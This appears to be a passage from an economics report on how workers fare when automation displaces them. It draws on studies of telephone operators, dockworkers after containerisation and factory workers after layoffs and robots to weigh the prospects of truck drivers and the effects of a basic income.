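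Truck drivers are older than the average worker, so retirement might seem likely to do much of the work. The official rates give only modest support to that idea. The 4.4 percent of heavy-truck drivers expected to leave the labour force each year is slightly below the 4.7 percent for all occupations. (The general figure includes jobs that many students and part-timers hold briefly, which raises it.)

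Age affects which drivers automation hurts. A driver who is 45 when a 25-year rollout begins will be 70 when it ends and can probably retire from the job. In a five-year rollout, the same driver is out of work by 50, perhaps 15 years before retirement. Judging by the displaced-worker survey, older drivers also have worse prospects after a layoff.

In 2017 the American Trucking Associations estimated that the industry was short of 48,000 drivers and forecast that the shortage would reach 175,000 by 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* (2018). Economists have been sceptical of such figures because people enter and leave trucking as pay rises and falls, much as they do in other blue-collar work, so a carrier that cannot find drivers may be offering too little pay.

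The 2026 figures fit a tight freight market better than a simple shortage of people. Trucking companies' prices rose about 10 percent between July and October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Yet average hourly pay for the industry's nonsupervisory workers rose only from $32.34 in June to $32.48 in September, though it may still catch up. Carrier Atlas' *Truck transportation adds 4,800 jobs in August BLS report* (2026) reports that employment in long-haul truckload carriage grew by 5,000 between January and August but was still 10,000 lower than a year earlier. Carriers were hiring again after a slump, so some of the people they hired may be drivers who had left.

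Even a real shortage would mostly delay the losses. If the five-year example also included 50,000 vacancies, the rollout would have to cover 450,000 posts, at 90,000 a year. In the first year, the vacancies and the 40,000 ordinary departures would absorb the entire change and nobody would be laid off, so a government that looked only at that year would conclude that drivers needed no help. But by the end of the fifth year, 270,000 drivers would have lost their jobs, only 10,000 fewer than without the vacancies.

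### Taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Driverless taxis are further along than driverless trucks, so taxi and ride-hailing drivers are the closest to an observed case of drivers losing work to automation. Waymo gave up on trucks in 2023 but runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. YipitData, a market research company, estimated that by April 2025 Waymo had 27 percent of ride-hailing bookings in the part of the city it served, up from almost nothing twenty months earlier.

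A robotaxi service's share of bookings does not measure how many drivers have lost work, because some passengers might otherwise have taken a bus or not made the trip. Official job counts are not much help either, because they are national and robotaxis operate in a limited number of cities. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' pay survey also misses roughly four in five taxi drivers. It counted 41,050 on employers' payrolls in May 2025, with median pay of $20.24 an hour, while the bureau's projections, which include the self-employed, start from 204,000 in 2024 and rise 11 percent by 2034.

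Competition from robotaxis would harm ride-hailing drivers differently from truckers on a payroll. Suppose 1,000 ride-hailing drivers share 2,000 trips an hour at $12 a trip, so each earns $24 an hour. Robotaxis then take a quarter of the trips. If all the drivers stay, each earns $18 an hour, but if 250 quit, the remaining 750 earn $24 again. The loss can appear as lower pay, fewer drivers or both, and a study that measured only one could miss most of it.

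No one has been laid off in either case. A driver who waits longer between trips still has an account with the app and would not normally count as a displaced worker or qualify for unemployment insurance. Income support that requires a layoff would not reach this driver, but a UBI would. At 2,000 hours a year, the driver's earnings fall from $48,000 to $36,000, and the scheme in Mankiw's example would make up $4,800 of the $12,000 lost.

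## Telephone operators after mechanical switching

Too few truckers have lost their jobs to driverless trucks to know how they will fare ten years later, but economists can trace what became of many American telephone operators who lost their work to machines a century ago. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that dial telephones left many women already working as operators in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Young women who reached working age afterwards found jobs at about the same rate as before.

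### The job and the machine

Before dial telephones, callers told an operator which number they wanted, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a socket on a switchboard. A big-city operator completed several hundred calls an hour at busy times, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019). The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, hired mainly young, white, American-born women as operators. It employed no Black operators until after 1940.

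In 1920 operators made up about 2 percent of all working women and about 4 percent of young, white, American-born ones. Many more women passed through the job, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point. By comparison, America's roughly 400,000 long-haul truckers make up about 0.25 percent of today's labour force.

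Dial switching automated local calls. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical pulse to the telephone exchange, where selectors moved step by step to complete the circuit. Connecting a local call was strictly routine work because the number determined which socket to use. AT&T expected to need up to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities. The women who stayed handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took more experience.

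A telephone company spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dial service. The final changeover, called a cutover, took a few minutes.

### Separating the dial from everything else

Cities switched to dial service at different times, so researchers can study its effect on operators by comparing cities that had switched with similar ones that had not. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. Both towns went through the same boom and slump in between, but only Lawrence had dial telephones. Comparing operators' lives before and after the switch would not be enough to isolate its effect, because between 1910 and 1940 more girls finished high school, offices hired more women, and the Depression destroyed jobs of every kind.

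Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers to mechanical switching from AT&T's records and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities that small usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. For each city, they used full census records to calculate the share of young women who were operators, had any job, were in school or were married.

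Their method, called difference-in-differences, works as follows. Take two imaginary towns where 3 percent of young working women are operators. The first switches to dial, and its share falls to 1.5 percent by the next census. The second keeps its switchboards, and its share rises to 3.3 percent as people make more calls. The estimated effect of the dial is

(change in the town that switched) − (change in the town that did not) = −1.5 − 0.3 = −1.8 percentage points.

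The calculation assumes that both towns would have changed in the same way without dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross checked the preceding decades and found that work, schooling and marriage had changed similarly in cities of similar size.

A harder problem is that AT&T might have automated first where workers were scarce and displaced operators would have found new jobs easily. Price supports this worry somewhat by attributing the Bell System's conversion chiefly to the rise in wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on the size of the network. Manual switching became unwieldy in big cities because every new subscriber had to be connectable to all the others. Population predicted whether a city switched far better than any other characteristic they tested, and their results did not change when they allowed for expected local job growth. A nationwide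 rise in wages would also have affected both Lawrence and Lowell.

Following individual operators was more difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to the ancestors in their family trees, to link 27,473 operators from the 1920 or 1930 census to the next one. They matched about three-quarters of these operators with working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, marital status and other characteristics. They compared the gap between operators and their neighbours in cities that adopted mechanical switching during the decade with the same gap in cities that did not. A local mill closure, for example, would hurt the neighbours too, so the comparison would not attribute its effects to mechanical switching.

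### Women who were already operators

After a city changed to mechanical switching, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between women who had been operators at the earlier census and their matched neighbours ten years later.

| Age at the first census | Extra chance of being an operator, without a cutover | Effect of a cutover on that chance | Effect of a cutover on the chance of having any job |
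|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 16.7 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
| 21–25 | 25.3 | −8.3 | −3.2 |
| 26 and over | 40.5 | −12.0 | −7.5 |

The oldest group had the most to lose because they were the most likely to have stayed at the switchboard. Women who were not working at all account for more than half of this group's loss of operator jobs. The effects on employment in the two younger groups are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

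Other jobs in the telephone industry and at private switchboards, such as those in hotels and hospitals, made up for only a small part of the jobs that operators lost. Among women of all ages who were still working, a cutover to mechanical switching raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation than before by about 10 percentage points and lowered the typical pay of their occupations by about 5 percent. Some moved away, especially those who had been over 20 at the first census.

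The harm to a woman who lost her job was probably greater than these averages suggest. The averages include everyone who was an operator at the first census, even women who had quit before their city switched. The census also did not ask about wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the median pay of her occupation. This means an operator who became a badly paid typist is counted as earning a typist's median pay.

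In 1933 Ethel Best of the federal Women's Bureau reported on a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in shops and eight in offices. The other 27 neither worked for the company nor had a job in another industry. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and later earned less.

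The loss therefore lasted for many of the older operators, at least within the period the census links cover. A woman recorded in 1920 and 1930 might have lost her job in 1921 or in 1929, so the follow-up could be as short as about a year. The study cannot show how quickly individuals recovered or whether some did so later.

### Young women who came later

Young women who reached working age after a cutover to mechanical switching had lost one of their main ways into work, yet their employment barely changed. The share of all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who were operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The shares who were in school or married did not clearly change either.

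The employment estimate has a wide margin of error, from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. On that estimate alone, it is just possible that none of the lost jobs was replaced, but the growth of other occupations makes this much less likely. The next table shows changes, in percentage points, among young women who were working.

| | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
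| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty-parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |

These shares would have risen somewhat anyway, because when there are fewer operators in the total, every other occupation makes up a larger part of it. For the two age groups together, this effect alone would have raised the restaurant share by only about 0.06 points, but it rose by 0.81. The secretarial share would have risen by about 0.18 points, but it rose by 0.52.

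Secretarial work paid about as much as switchboard work, but restaurant work paid less. The typical pay of the occupations held by women aged 16 to 20 therefore fell by about 2 percent, with no clear change for those aged 21 to 25. For newcomers as a group, other jobs largely replaced the lost ones, though some of the youngest women ended up in lower-paid jobs.

Feigenbaum and Gross considered several explanations for the new jobs. The best supported is that employers found new uses for women they could now hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. This is new-task creation, even though typing and shorthand were old skills. Restaurant work showed no such pattern. Cheaper telephone service does not explain the new jobs, because companies usually raised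 their rates after a cutover. The women entering secretarial and restaurant work did not seem to push out other groups. Wages showed no clear fall, though the data could not rule out a change of 10 percent either way.

The recovery also depended on the local economy. In the cities hit hardest by the first years of the Depression, young women's employment did fall after cutovers. The effects were worse in cities with a lot of manufacturing, where most of the jobs went to men.

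A universal payment would have done the most for the older operators who stopped working. Public unemployment insurance did not begin paying benefits in the United States until 1936, and a payment to each individual would have reached a married woman whatever her husband earned. But the telephone companies knew which operators they had displaced, so a government could have helped these women without paying everyone. The case for a universal payment is stronger for a 16-year-old who became a waitress because the telephone company was no longer hiring operators, since she had never lost a job. But girls in her position lost little on average, and a modest payment would have covered that loss.

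### How far truckers resemble operators

Truckers should expect to fare worse than the operators did, because they are older. In 1920 more than two-thirds of operators in the telephone industry were white women aged 25 or under, whereas truck drivers are older than the average worker. The oldest operators, who fared worst, are the closest match for a trucker in his forties or fifties, but many of those operators were only in their late twenties or thirties.

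Marriage also made part of the operators' loss harder to see. Of the operators and neighbours who were single at the first census, 71 percent had married by the next. Only 41 percent of everyone traced between the two censuses still had a job at the second. Many operators would have left paid work within a few years anyway, and a husband's wage could replace some of what they lost. Most truckers expect to work until they retire, often with a family relying on their pay, so losing their jobs would cost them more years of earnings.

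Young women who would have become operators also had an unusually good alternative. Fewer than one in four working women outside farming had a white-collar job in 1900, but nearly half did by 1950, and an aspiring operator could become a typist without taking a pay cut. Truck driving pays well for a job that needs no degree, so unless a similar occupation expands, young people who would have become truckers could lose much more than these women did. However, cheaper freight may create jobs elsewhere, which dial telephones do not seem to have done.

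Dial switching spread slowly. The first commercial automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but the Bell System began planning its own conversion only in 1919. By 1930, 32 percent of its telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60 percent did. The last ones switched in 1978. In separate work on the delay, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the operators' work was tied to almost every other part of AT&T's business, so the company had to reorganise around the machines before they were useful. Meanwhile, people made more calls. Price reports that the number of operators rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in mid-century before falling to 40,000 by 1984. The national total therefore grew during decades in which city after city replaced most of its young operators.

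Within each city, however, the change was sudden. A switchboard needed a full staff until the cutover, so a company could not shrink its workforce as women left. A trucking company can replace a few trucks at a time, which gives truckers an advantage over operators if the rollout is slow. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that the American labour market absorbed about two-thirds of the shifts in demand caused by automation over the past four decades. In the paper's simulation of artificial intelligence reaching the same scale by 2030, the labour market absorbs less than a third of the shifts at first and another third over the next two decades.

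## Dockworkers and the income guarantee that came with containers

As machines took over the loading of ships, unions bargained for a guaranteed income for many American dockworkers. These dockworkers therefore fared better than most displaced telephone operators, who could keep their income only by finding other work. The guarantee protected long-serving dockworkers well, but it did much less for casual workers and nothing for the young people who might once have found work on the docks.

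### Loading a ship before and after containers

Before containers, dockworkers (also called longshoremen) loaded most manufactured goods piece by piece. Men on the pier stacked crates, sacks and barrels into slings, a winch lifted each sling aboard, and men in the hold packed the cargo by hand. In a 1954 study of one voyage by the S.S. Warrior, described in City Journal, cargo handling at the two ports made up 37 percent of the total cost of getting the goods to their destination.

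A container is a steel box packed at a factory or warehouse. At the port, a crane lifts it onto the ship without anyone handling the goods inside.

Suppose a ship takes 5,000 tons of cargo. A gang of 20 loading 15 tons of loose goods an hour would need about 6,700 hours of labour. In 15-ton containers, the same cargo fills 333 boxes. A crane that lifts 20 boxes an hour, with 20 people working around it, loads them in under 17 hours, or about 330 hours of labour. Output per person rises from less than one ton an hour to 15. Actual figures for the Pacific coast are of the same order. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Annual Report 1999* (1999) gives 239.5 million tons of cargo and 22.0 million paid hours, or nearly 11 tons an hour, although that includes bulk cargo such as grain.

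Some of the labour moved inland, because somebody still has to pack the box.

### The Pacific coast agreement of 1960

In October 1960 the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for shipping lines and port employers, signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* with the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU). The agreement let employers change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need.

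By custom, employers had assigned eight men to the hold at each hatch, and four rested while four worked. The new minimum was four men, or six for unloading by hand and eight for loading by hand. Dockworkers no longer had to move goods from one pallet to another on the pier before loading them. Employers could exceed the old limit of 2,100 pounds a sling wherever the method of work had changed. The union could still object to exhausting work, but its members had to keep working during a dispute unless there was a genuine risk to health or safety.

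In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, a total of $29 million. They could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) sets out what fully registered dockworkers received:

- Employers could not lay them off because of higher productivity.
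- If machines cut their work below 35 hours a week, the fund would make up their basic pay to that level. It would not do so if trade had slumped, and it deducted unemployment insurance and earnings from other jobs.
- A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension. He could take it as a lump sum at 65, or retire from 62 and draw $220 a month for three years.

Nobody drew the weekly guarantee between 1961 and 1966, so at the end the fund paid out the $13 million set aside for it as bonuses of about $1,223 each.

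One reason is that the agreement came several years before most of the containers. The Bureau dates the sharpest rise in productivity to the late 1960s. As late as 1965, employers were asking for changes to holidays and days off to have enough men. Early retirement and limits on recruitment also kept the number of dockworkers close to the number needed. The ILWU's Pacific coast workforce fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, about 2 percent a year, slow enough for retirement to absorb most of the loss.

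A second fund, for 1966 to 1971, raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and ran short of money. By then containers were quickly reducing the available work, and in July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days. The strike ended in February 1972 with a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers and 18 hours for probationary ones.

Employers capped their contribution to the new guarantee at $5.2 million a year, rising to $6 million from mid-1973. If claims in any week exceeded a fifty-second of the annual sum, everyone's payment shrank by the same percentage. Six million dollars a year came to about $460 for each of the 13,000 dockworkers then under contract, so the plan could support a minority through a long spell without work but not the whole workforce. The guarantee protected workers' incomes but not the jobs in any particular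 port, and from 1975 a dockworker who refused a transfer from a port with little work to a busier one lost it altogether.

### New York's guaranteed annual income

On the Atlantic coast, New York members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) refused in 1958 to handle containers that other workers had packed. Two years later an arbitration board ordered employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on each ton of containerised cargo, to compensate dockworkers for lost work.

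The income guarantee came out of a dispute over gang sizes. Employers wanted to cut the standard gang of 20, and after a strike in early 1965 the New York dockworkers accepted gangs of 18 from April 1966 and 17 from October 1967. In exchange, the employers guaranteed 1,600 hours' basic pay a year. Other ports followed on different terms, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) records them.

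| Port | Hours guaranteed a year, April 1966 | Hours guaranteed a year, October 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1,600 | 2,080 |
| Boston | 1,600 (verbal agreement) | 2,080 |
| Philadelphia | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Baltimore | None | 1,800 |
| Hampton Roads, Virginia | None | 1,700 |

A guarantee of 2,080 hours equals 40 hours a week for a year. To qualify in New York, a dockworker needed 700 paid hours in the previous year, about a third of full-time work. He also had to be available, and he lost eight hours of his guarantee for each day he failed to report or refused a job.

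Let *w* be the basic hourly wage, *G* the hours guaranteed, *r* the number of days refused or missed, and *E* everything the man received in wages, holiday pay and unemployment benefit. The payment was

*w* × (*G* − 8*r*) − *E*,

or nothing if the result was negative. In late 1970 the basic wage was $4.60, so the guarantee was worth $9,568 a year. A man who found only 900 hours of work at that rate earned $4,140 and received another $5,428.

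If the same man worked 100 more hours, his wages rose by $460 and his guarantee payment fell by $460. He gained nothing from extra work until he passed the guaranteed level, so New York relied on its attendance rule to make men work. In Mankiw's example of a negative income tax, by contrast, a person keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar.

This led to the complaint that dockworkers were paid for doing nothing. In Time's *More pay for little or no work?*, men "badge in" at a hiring hall at 7:30 in the morning with a plastic card. By nine o'clock "the unlucky ones have gone to work", and the rest can go home to watch television or leave for a second job. The description is unkind but fits the rules, since a man with no work to go to had met all the plan's requirements. In *Working Class Community of Informal Resistance*, DiFazio (1981) studied senior Brooklyn dockworkers who rarely worked and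 still received a full year's pay. He was interested in how they kept up a community away from the workplace, which bears on the fear that people with an income but no job will lose their sense of purpose.

At the 1970 wage, the guarantee cost up to $9.6 million a year for every 1,000 men with no work at all. The public paid part of this through unemployment benefit, and employers paid the rest. During the 1968 negotiations, employers in other ports said they could not afford New York's guarantee of 2,080 hours. Boston limited its costs by excluding anyone hired after October 1, 1968, and by increasing the penalty for refusing work to four days' pay for a fourth offence.

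### Registered dockworkers, casuals and warehouse workers

Registered dockworkers on the Pacific coast did very well in the long run. Those who worked full time earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). But the number of fully registered longshoremen and clerks fell from 9,162 in 1977 to 6,729 in 1997 (Pacific Maritime Association, 1998). The fall in New York and New Jersey was much steeper, from 35,000 in the 1950s to 3,500 more recently, according to Capital & Main, though the smaller workforce handles far more cargo.

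Casual workers had no such protection. On the Pacific coast, hiring halls offer each day's jobs to fully registered workers first, then to probationary workers and finally to casuals. Suppose a port has 70 fully registered workers, 20 probationary workers and 10 casuals, but only 75 jobs one day. All 70 fully registered workers get jobs, as do five probationary workers, and the casuals get none. A quarter of the work has disappeared, but the guarantee costs nothing because everyone it covers is still working. This may be another reason nobody drew the weekly guarantee in the first Pacific agreement. The 1972 plan gave probationary workers half the protection of a full member and left casuals out.

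Warehouse workers gained some of the work that dockworkers lost. Many who packed containers inland belonged to the Teamsters, and the right to this work was a central issue in the 1971–72 strike. To help pay for the weekly guarantee, the settlement included a tax of $1 a ton on containers packed by anyone outside the ILWU within 50 miles of a port. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained, and a federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May 1972, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*. The warehouse workers kept the packing work but did not receive the dockworkers' guarantee.

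The people who lost most may be those who never became dockworkers. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, concludes that the city's unions had some success protecting their members' jobs and less in preserving blue-collar jobs for later generations. The same thing happened to Pacific coast clerks under a later contract that introduced scanners to track containers. Bacon, in *The Barbed Wire Straitjacket*, expected about 400 of the 1,200 clerks' jobs to disappear eventually, although every current clerk was guaranteed 40 hours' work a week for the rest of their career.

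For existing members, then, the loss of work was mostly temporary or didn't reduce their pay, although the occupation lost the work permanently. A UBI would have changed little for a registered dockworker in New York, whose guarantee already matched full-time basic pay. It would have helped a casual worker who stopped getting jobs and a dockworker's son who had to look for work elsewhere.

### The 2024 strike and the contract of 2025

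The two coasts still deal with automation differently. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* quotes a clause, accepted by ILWU members, which recognises that robotics "will replace a certain number of equipment operators". In exchange, the union has the right to maintain and repair the machines, and the weekly pay guarantee continues.

The ILA has tried to keep automation out of the ports. Its members struck for three days in October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, on condition that the union and employers settled automation and other issues by January 15, 2025. The two sides reached a deal in early January, and SupplyChainBrain (2025) reports that nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it. The contract still bars equipment that runs with no human involvement.

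A Journal of Commerce analysis published by S&P Global estimated that the raise will add $4.95 billion to labour costs through 2030, assuming that hours worked grow by 4.3 percent a year. If trade grows more slowly, the raise will cost less, but employers will have more workers than they need and a stronger reason to automate.

A ban on automation keeps jobs open to newcomers, which the income guarantees of the 1960s did not do. But it also prevents the savings that could pay for a guarantee.

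### Whether truck drivers could bargain for the same

Dockworkers could bargain for a share of the savings because ships need ports and ports cannot be moved, so employers could not bypass them. The Los Angeles Times' *How longshoremen command $100K salaries in era of globalization and automation* (2015) adds that a single contract covering the whole Pacific coast stops shipping companies from playing one port's workers off against another's. Employers and unions also kept a list of registered workers, so they knew whom to pay.

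Long-haul truckers have almost none of the dockworkers' bargaining power. Many have no union, and freight can switch to another carrier if one carrier's drivers strike. Owner-operators have even less power, because American competition law generally treats them as separate businesses and they risk breaking it if they set prices together. Drivers at unionised companies such as UPS have the best chance of winning a similar guarantee. So far the Teamsters' most visible response has been to challenge driverless permits in California, which is closer to the ILA's approach than to the 1960 agreement.

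The savings may also be too small, or go to a company other than the drivers' employer. In the earlier cost example, a carrier gains $150 on a 600-mile driverless run and spends $105 of it on local driving, leaving $45. A truck that covers 250,000 miles a year makes about 417 such runs and saves $18,750. It replaces two and a half drivers, so the carrier saves $7,500 a year per driver replaced. That is about an eighth of a heavy-truck driver's median pay, and far too little to fund a guarantee like New York's. Aurora would collect $212,500 a year in subscription fees for the same truck. Running and developing the system may use up most of that at first, but if those costs fall, much of the gain from automation will go to a company that never employed the drivers and has no contract with them.

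A slow rollout of driverless trucks would make an income guarantee much more affordable, as the slow rollout of containers did on the Pacific coast. In the earlier example of a 25-year rollout, ordinary departures could cover all the lost jobs for the first 15 years, so carriers could promise at little cost to lay nobody off during that time. Even then, a union contract would probably leave owner-operators in the same position as casual dockworkers, who were outside the guarantee and the first to lose work. A government scheme for displaced drivers could cover owner-operators without a union. So could a UBI, but $12,000 a year would be far less than the full-time basic wages that the New York guarantee provided.

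## Factory workers after robots and import competition

Most American factory workers who lost their jobs had no income guarantee like the dockworkers', and many never again earned what they could have expected to earn had they kept those jobs. Six years after mass layoffs in the early 1980s, long-serving Pennsylvania workers still earned about 25 percent less than expected. Areas that lost factory work to Chinese imports after 2000 had more than replaced the jobs by 2019, but the new jobs went mostly to newcomers rather than to the people who had been laid off. Earnings losses were much smaller among Swedish workers whose occupations shrank over decades.

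### Earnings after a mass layoff

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used quarterly records of Pennsylvania workers' pay from 1974 to 1986. They followed people who had spent at least six years with one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986. The records did not give the reason for leaving, so the researchers concentrated on firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak, because most people who left such firms had probably not chosen to go.

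They measured each loss against what the worker would have earned without the layoff, which they estimated from the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose two steelworkers each earn $24,000, and one loses his job. Six years later he earns $20,000 and the other earns $27,000. His loss that year is counted as $7,000, although his pay has fallen by only $4,000.

Displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the layoff, partly because struggling firms temporarily sent people home. They dropped sharply when the job ended, recovered somewhat, and stopped improving after about the third year. Six years after the layoff, workers earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, in 1987 dollars. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that comparing later pay with pay in the last year before the layoff would have cut their estimate of the loss by about half. The official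 displaced-worker survey compares new pay with pay in the lost job, so it probably understates the loss too.

Factory workers who found another factory job had earnings losses of 18 to 20 percent, whether or not they stayed in the same industry. Those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. A long-haul driver whose occupation is disappearing may have to leave it, so the larger figure could be the better guide. Even if the economy throughout Pennsylvania had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average loss would have been only about 30 percent smaller.

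The 25 percent loss is an average for workers who earned some wages in every calendar year, because the sample left out everyone else. Leaving them out may also explain why the loss varied little with age, since older workers are more likely to stop working after a layoff.

Losing 25 percent of earnings would cost a heavy-truck driver on median pay about $14,650 a year. Under the UBI in Mankiw's example, the driver's tax would fall by 20 percent of the lost pay, which would replace $2,930 of it. A larger basic income would not replace more of the loss unless the tax rate rose too.

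### Skills that employers stop paying for

Jacobson and colleagues could not tell why the losses lasted. One possibility was that the workers' old employers had paid unusually well. In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Woodbury and co-authors (2020) tested this on people who lost jobs in the Great Recession and found that it explained only 11 percent of the average loss. Most of the loss came from lower hourly wages, which recovered slowly if at all. They concluded that displaced workers had mainly lost the use of specific skills, or a job that suited them well.

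Technology can make those skills obsolete while a worker is still using them. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. The workers had lost their jobs for many reasons, so this figure is not the share of layoffs caused by technology. Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to measure how much more often employers in each occupation asked for computer and software skills in 2017 than in 2007. Earnings fell most for workers who lost jobs in occupations where these requirements had grown fastest, mainly because they had to change occupation.

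For example, a drafter who works by hand may keep the job for years because the employer is used to the old method. If the firm closes for reasons unrelated to software, the drafter takes a lower-paid job that still uses some of the old skills. The loss of pay lasts because every other firm wants drafters who can use design software.

A technology can harm experienced workers even if it creates jobs in their occupation. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) linked patents to the careers of individual workers. Labour-saving inventions predicted lower earnings and more job loss for workers of every kind. Inventions that made labour more productive raised employment and total pay in the affected occupations, but older and highly paid workers there still tended to end up worse off.

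### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, found much smaller losses. They followed about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and working in 1985, and added up their earnings from 1986 to 2013. They classed an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation had fallen by more than 25 percent since the mid-1980s. Declining occupations included typists, office telephone operators and machine fitters. They compared people in these occupations with others of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings.

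Workers who started in a declining occupation earned 2 to 5 percent less over the 28 years and worked two to six months less. The lower figures come from comparisons within similar occupations and industries. Declines that Edin and colleagues could link to a particular technology had about the same effect as other declines.

Losses were larger than average for the lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation, who lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues suggest that people who earned little in their first occupation also took longer to find a new job. Better-paid workers often left before they had to. Changing occupation was common across the whole sample, with only 29 percent in the same one in 2013 as in 1985.

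The Swedish and Pennsylvanian figures differ partly because Jacobson and colleagues counted only workers who had left a shrinking firm, while Edin and colleagues counted everyone who started in the occupation, including people who kept their jobs until they chose to leave. If 15 of every 100 workers in an occupation lose their jobs and earn 25 percent less, and the other 85 lose nothing, the average loss is 3.75 percent. That is within the Swedish range, even though each displaced worker has done as badly as those in Pennsylvania.

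The average loss also depends on how fast the jobs disappear, as the earlier trucking example shows. In the five-year rollout, 280,000 of 400,000 drivers lose their jobs. If each then earns 25 percent less, and those who leave for other reasons lose nothing, the average loss across all 400,000 is 17.5 percent. In the 25-year rollout, carriers hire another 192,000 drivers, and 72,000 of the 592,000 total lose their jobs, which makes the average loss about 3 percent. Average losses could therefore resemble Sweden's in a slow rollout and be much closer to Pennsylvania's in a fast one.

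Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may also have helped, but they are probably not the main explanation, because Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in less precise American data. Mass layoffs also hurt whole towns at once, so displaced workers compete for jobs just as local shops and builders are losing customers.

### Industrial robots and local jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without a human operator. Between 1993 and 2007, American industry added about one robot for every thousand workers. Carmakers used 38 percent of all robots.

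Nobody had counted the robots in each town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how many to expect from the kinds of industry there. In simplified form, an area's exposure is

the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs) × (the robots that industry added per thousand workers).

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared employment and wages across 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. An area's exposure to robots from one industry is that industry's share of local jobs multiplied by the number of robots it adds per thousand workers. If carmakers add 25 robots per thousand workers, a town with 20 percent of its jobs in carmaking has an exposure of 5 from that industry, and a town with 2 percent has an exposure of 0.5.

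American manufacturers might have bought robots because their industry was already in trouble and would have cut jobs anyway. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the part of American adoption that came from better technology. They also found that areas with high and low exposure to robots had followed similar trends between 1970 and 1990. The result held when they left out the most exposed areas, including Detroit, and when they accounted for Chinese imports.

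One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with less exposed areas. Many of the lost jobs were outside factories. In one set of estimates, manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in employment. Much of the rest came from businesses such as shops, builders and personal services, which had fewer customers once local people earned less.

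The national loss per robot was smaller than the local one because robots made goods cheaper for buyers everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it at 3.3 jobs, which adds up to about 400,000 jobs in total. This figure is less certain than the local one because a comparison between areas cannot detect a benefit that all of them share. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate that benefit with a model in which robots and people compete for tasks.

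Some of the local jobs may have come back at lower wages. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment effect was 40 percent smaller and the wage effect was 40 percent larger. They suggest that falling wages may have led employers to hire again.

### Chinese imports: the place recovers first

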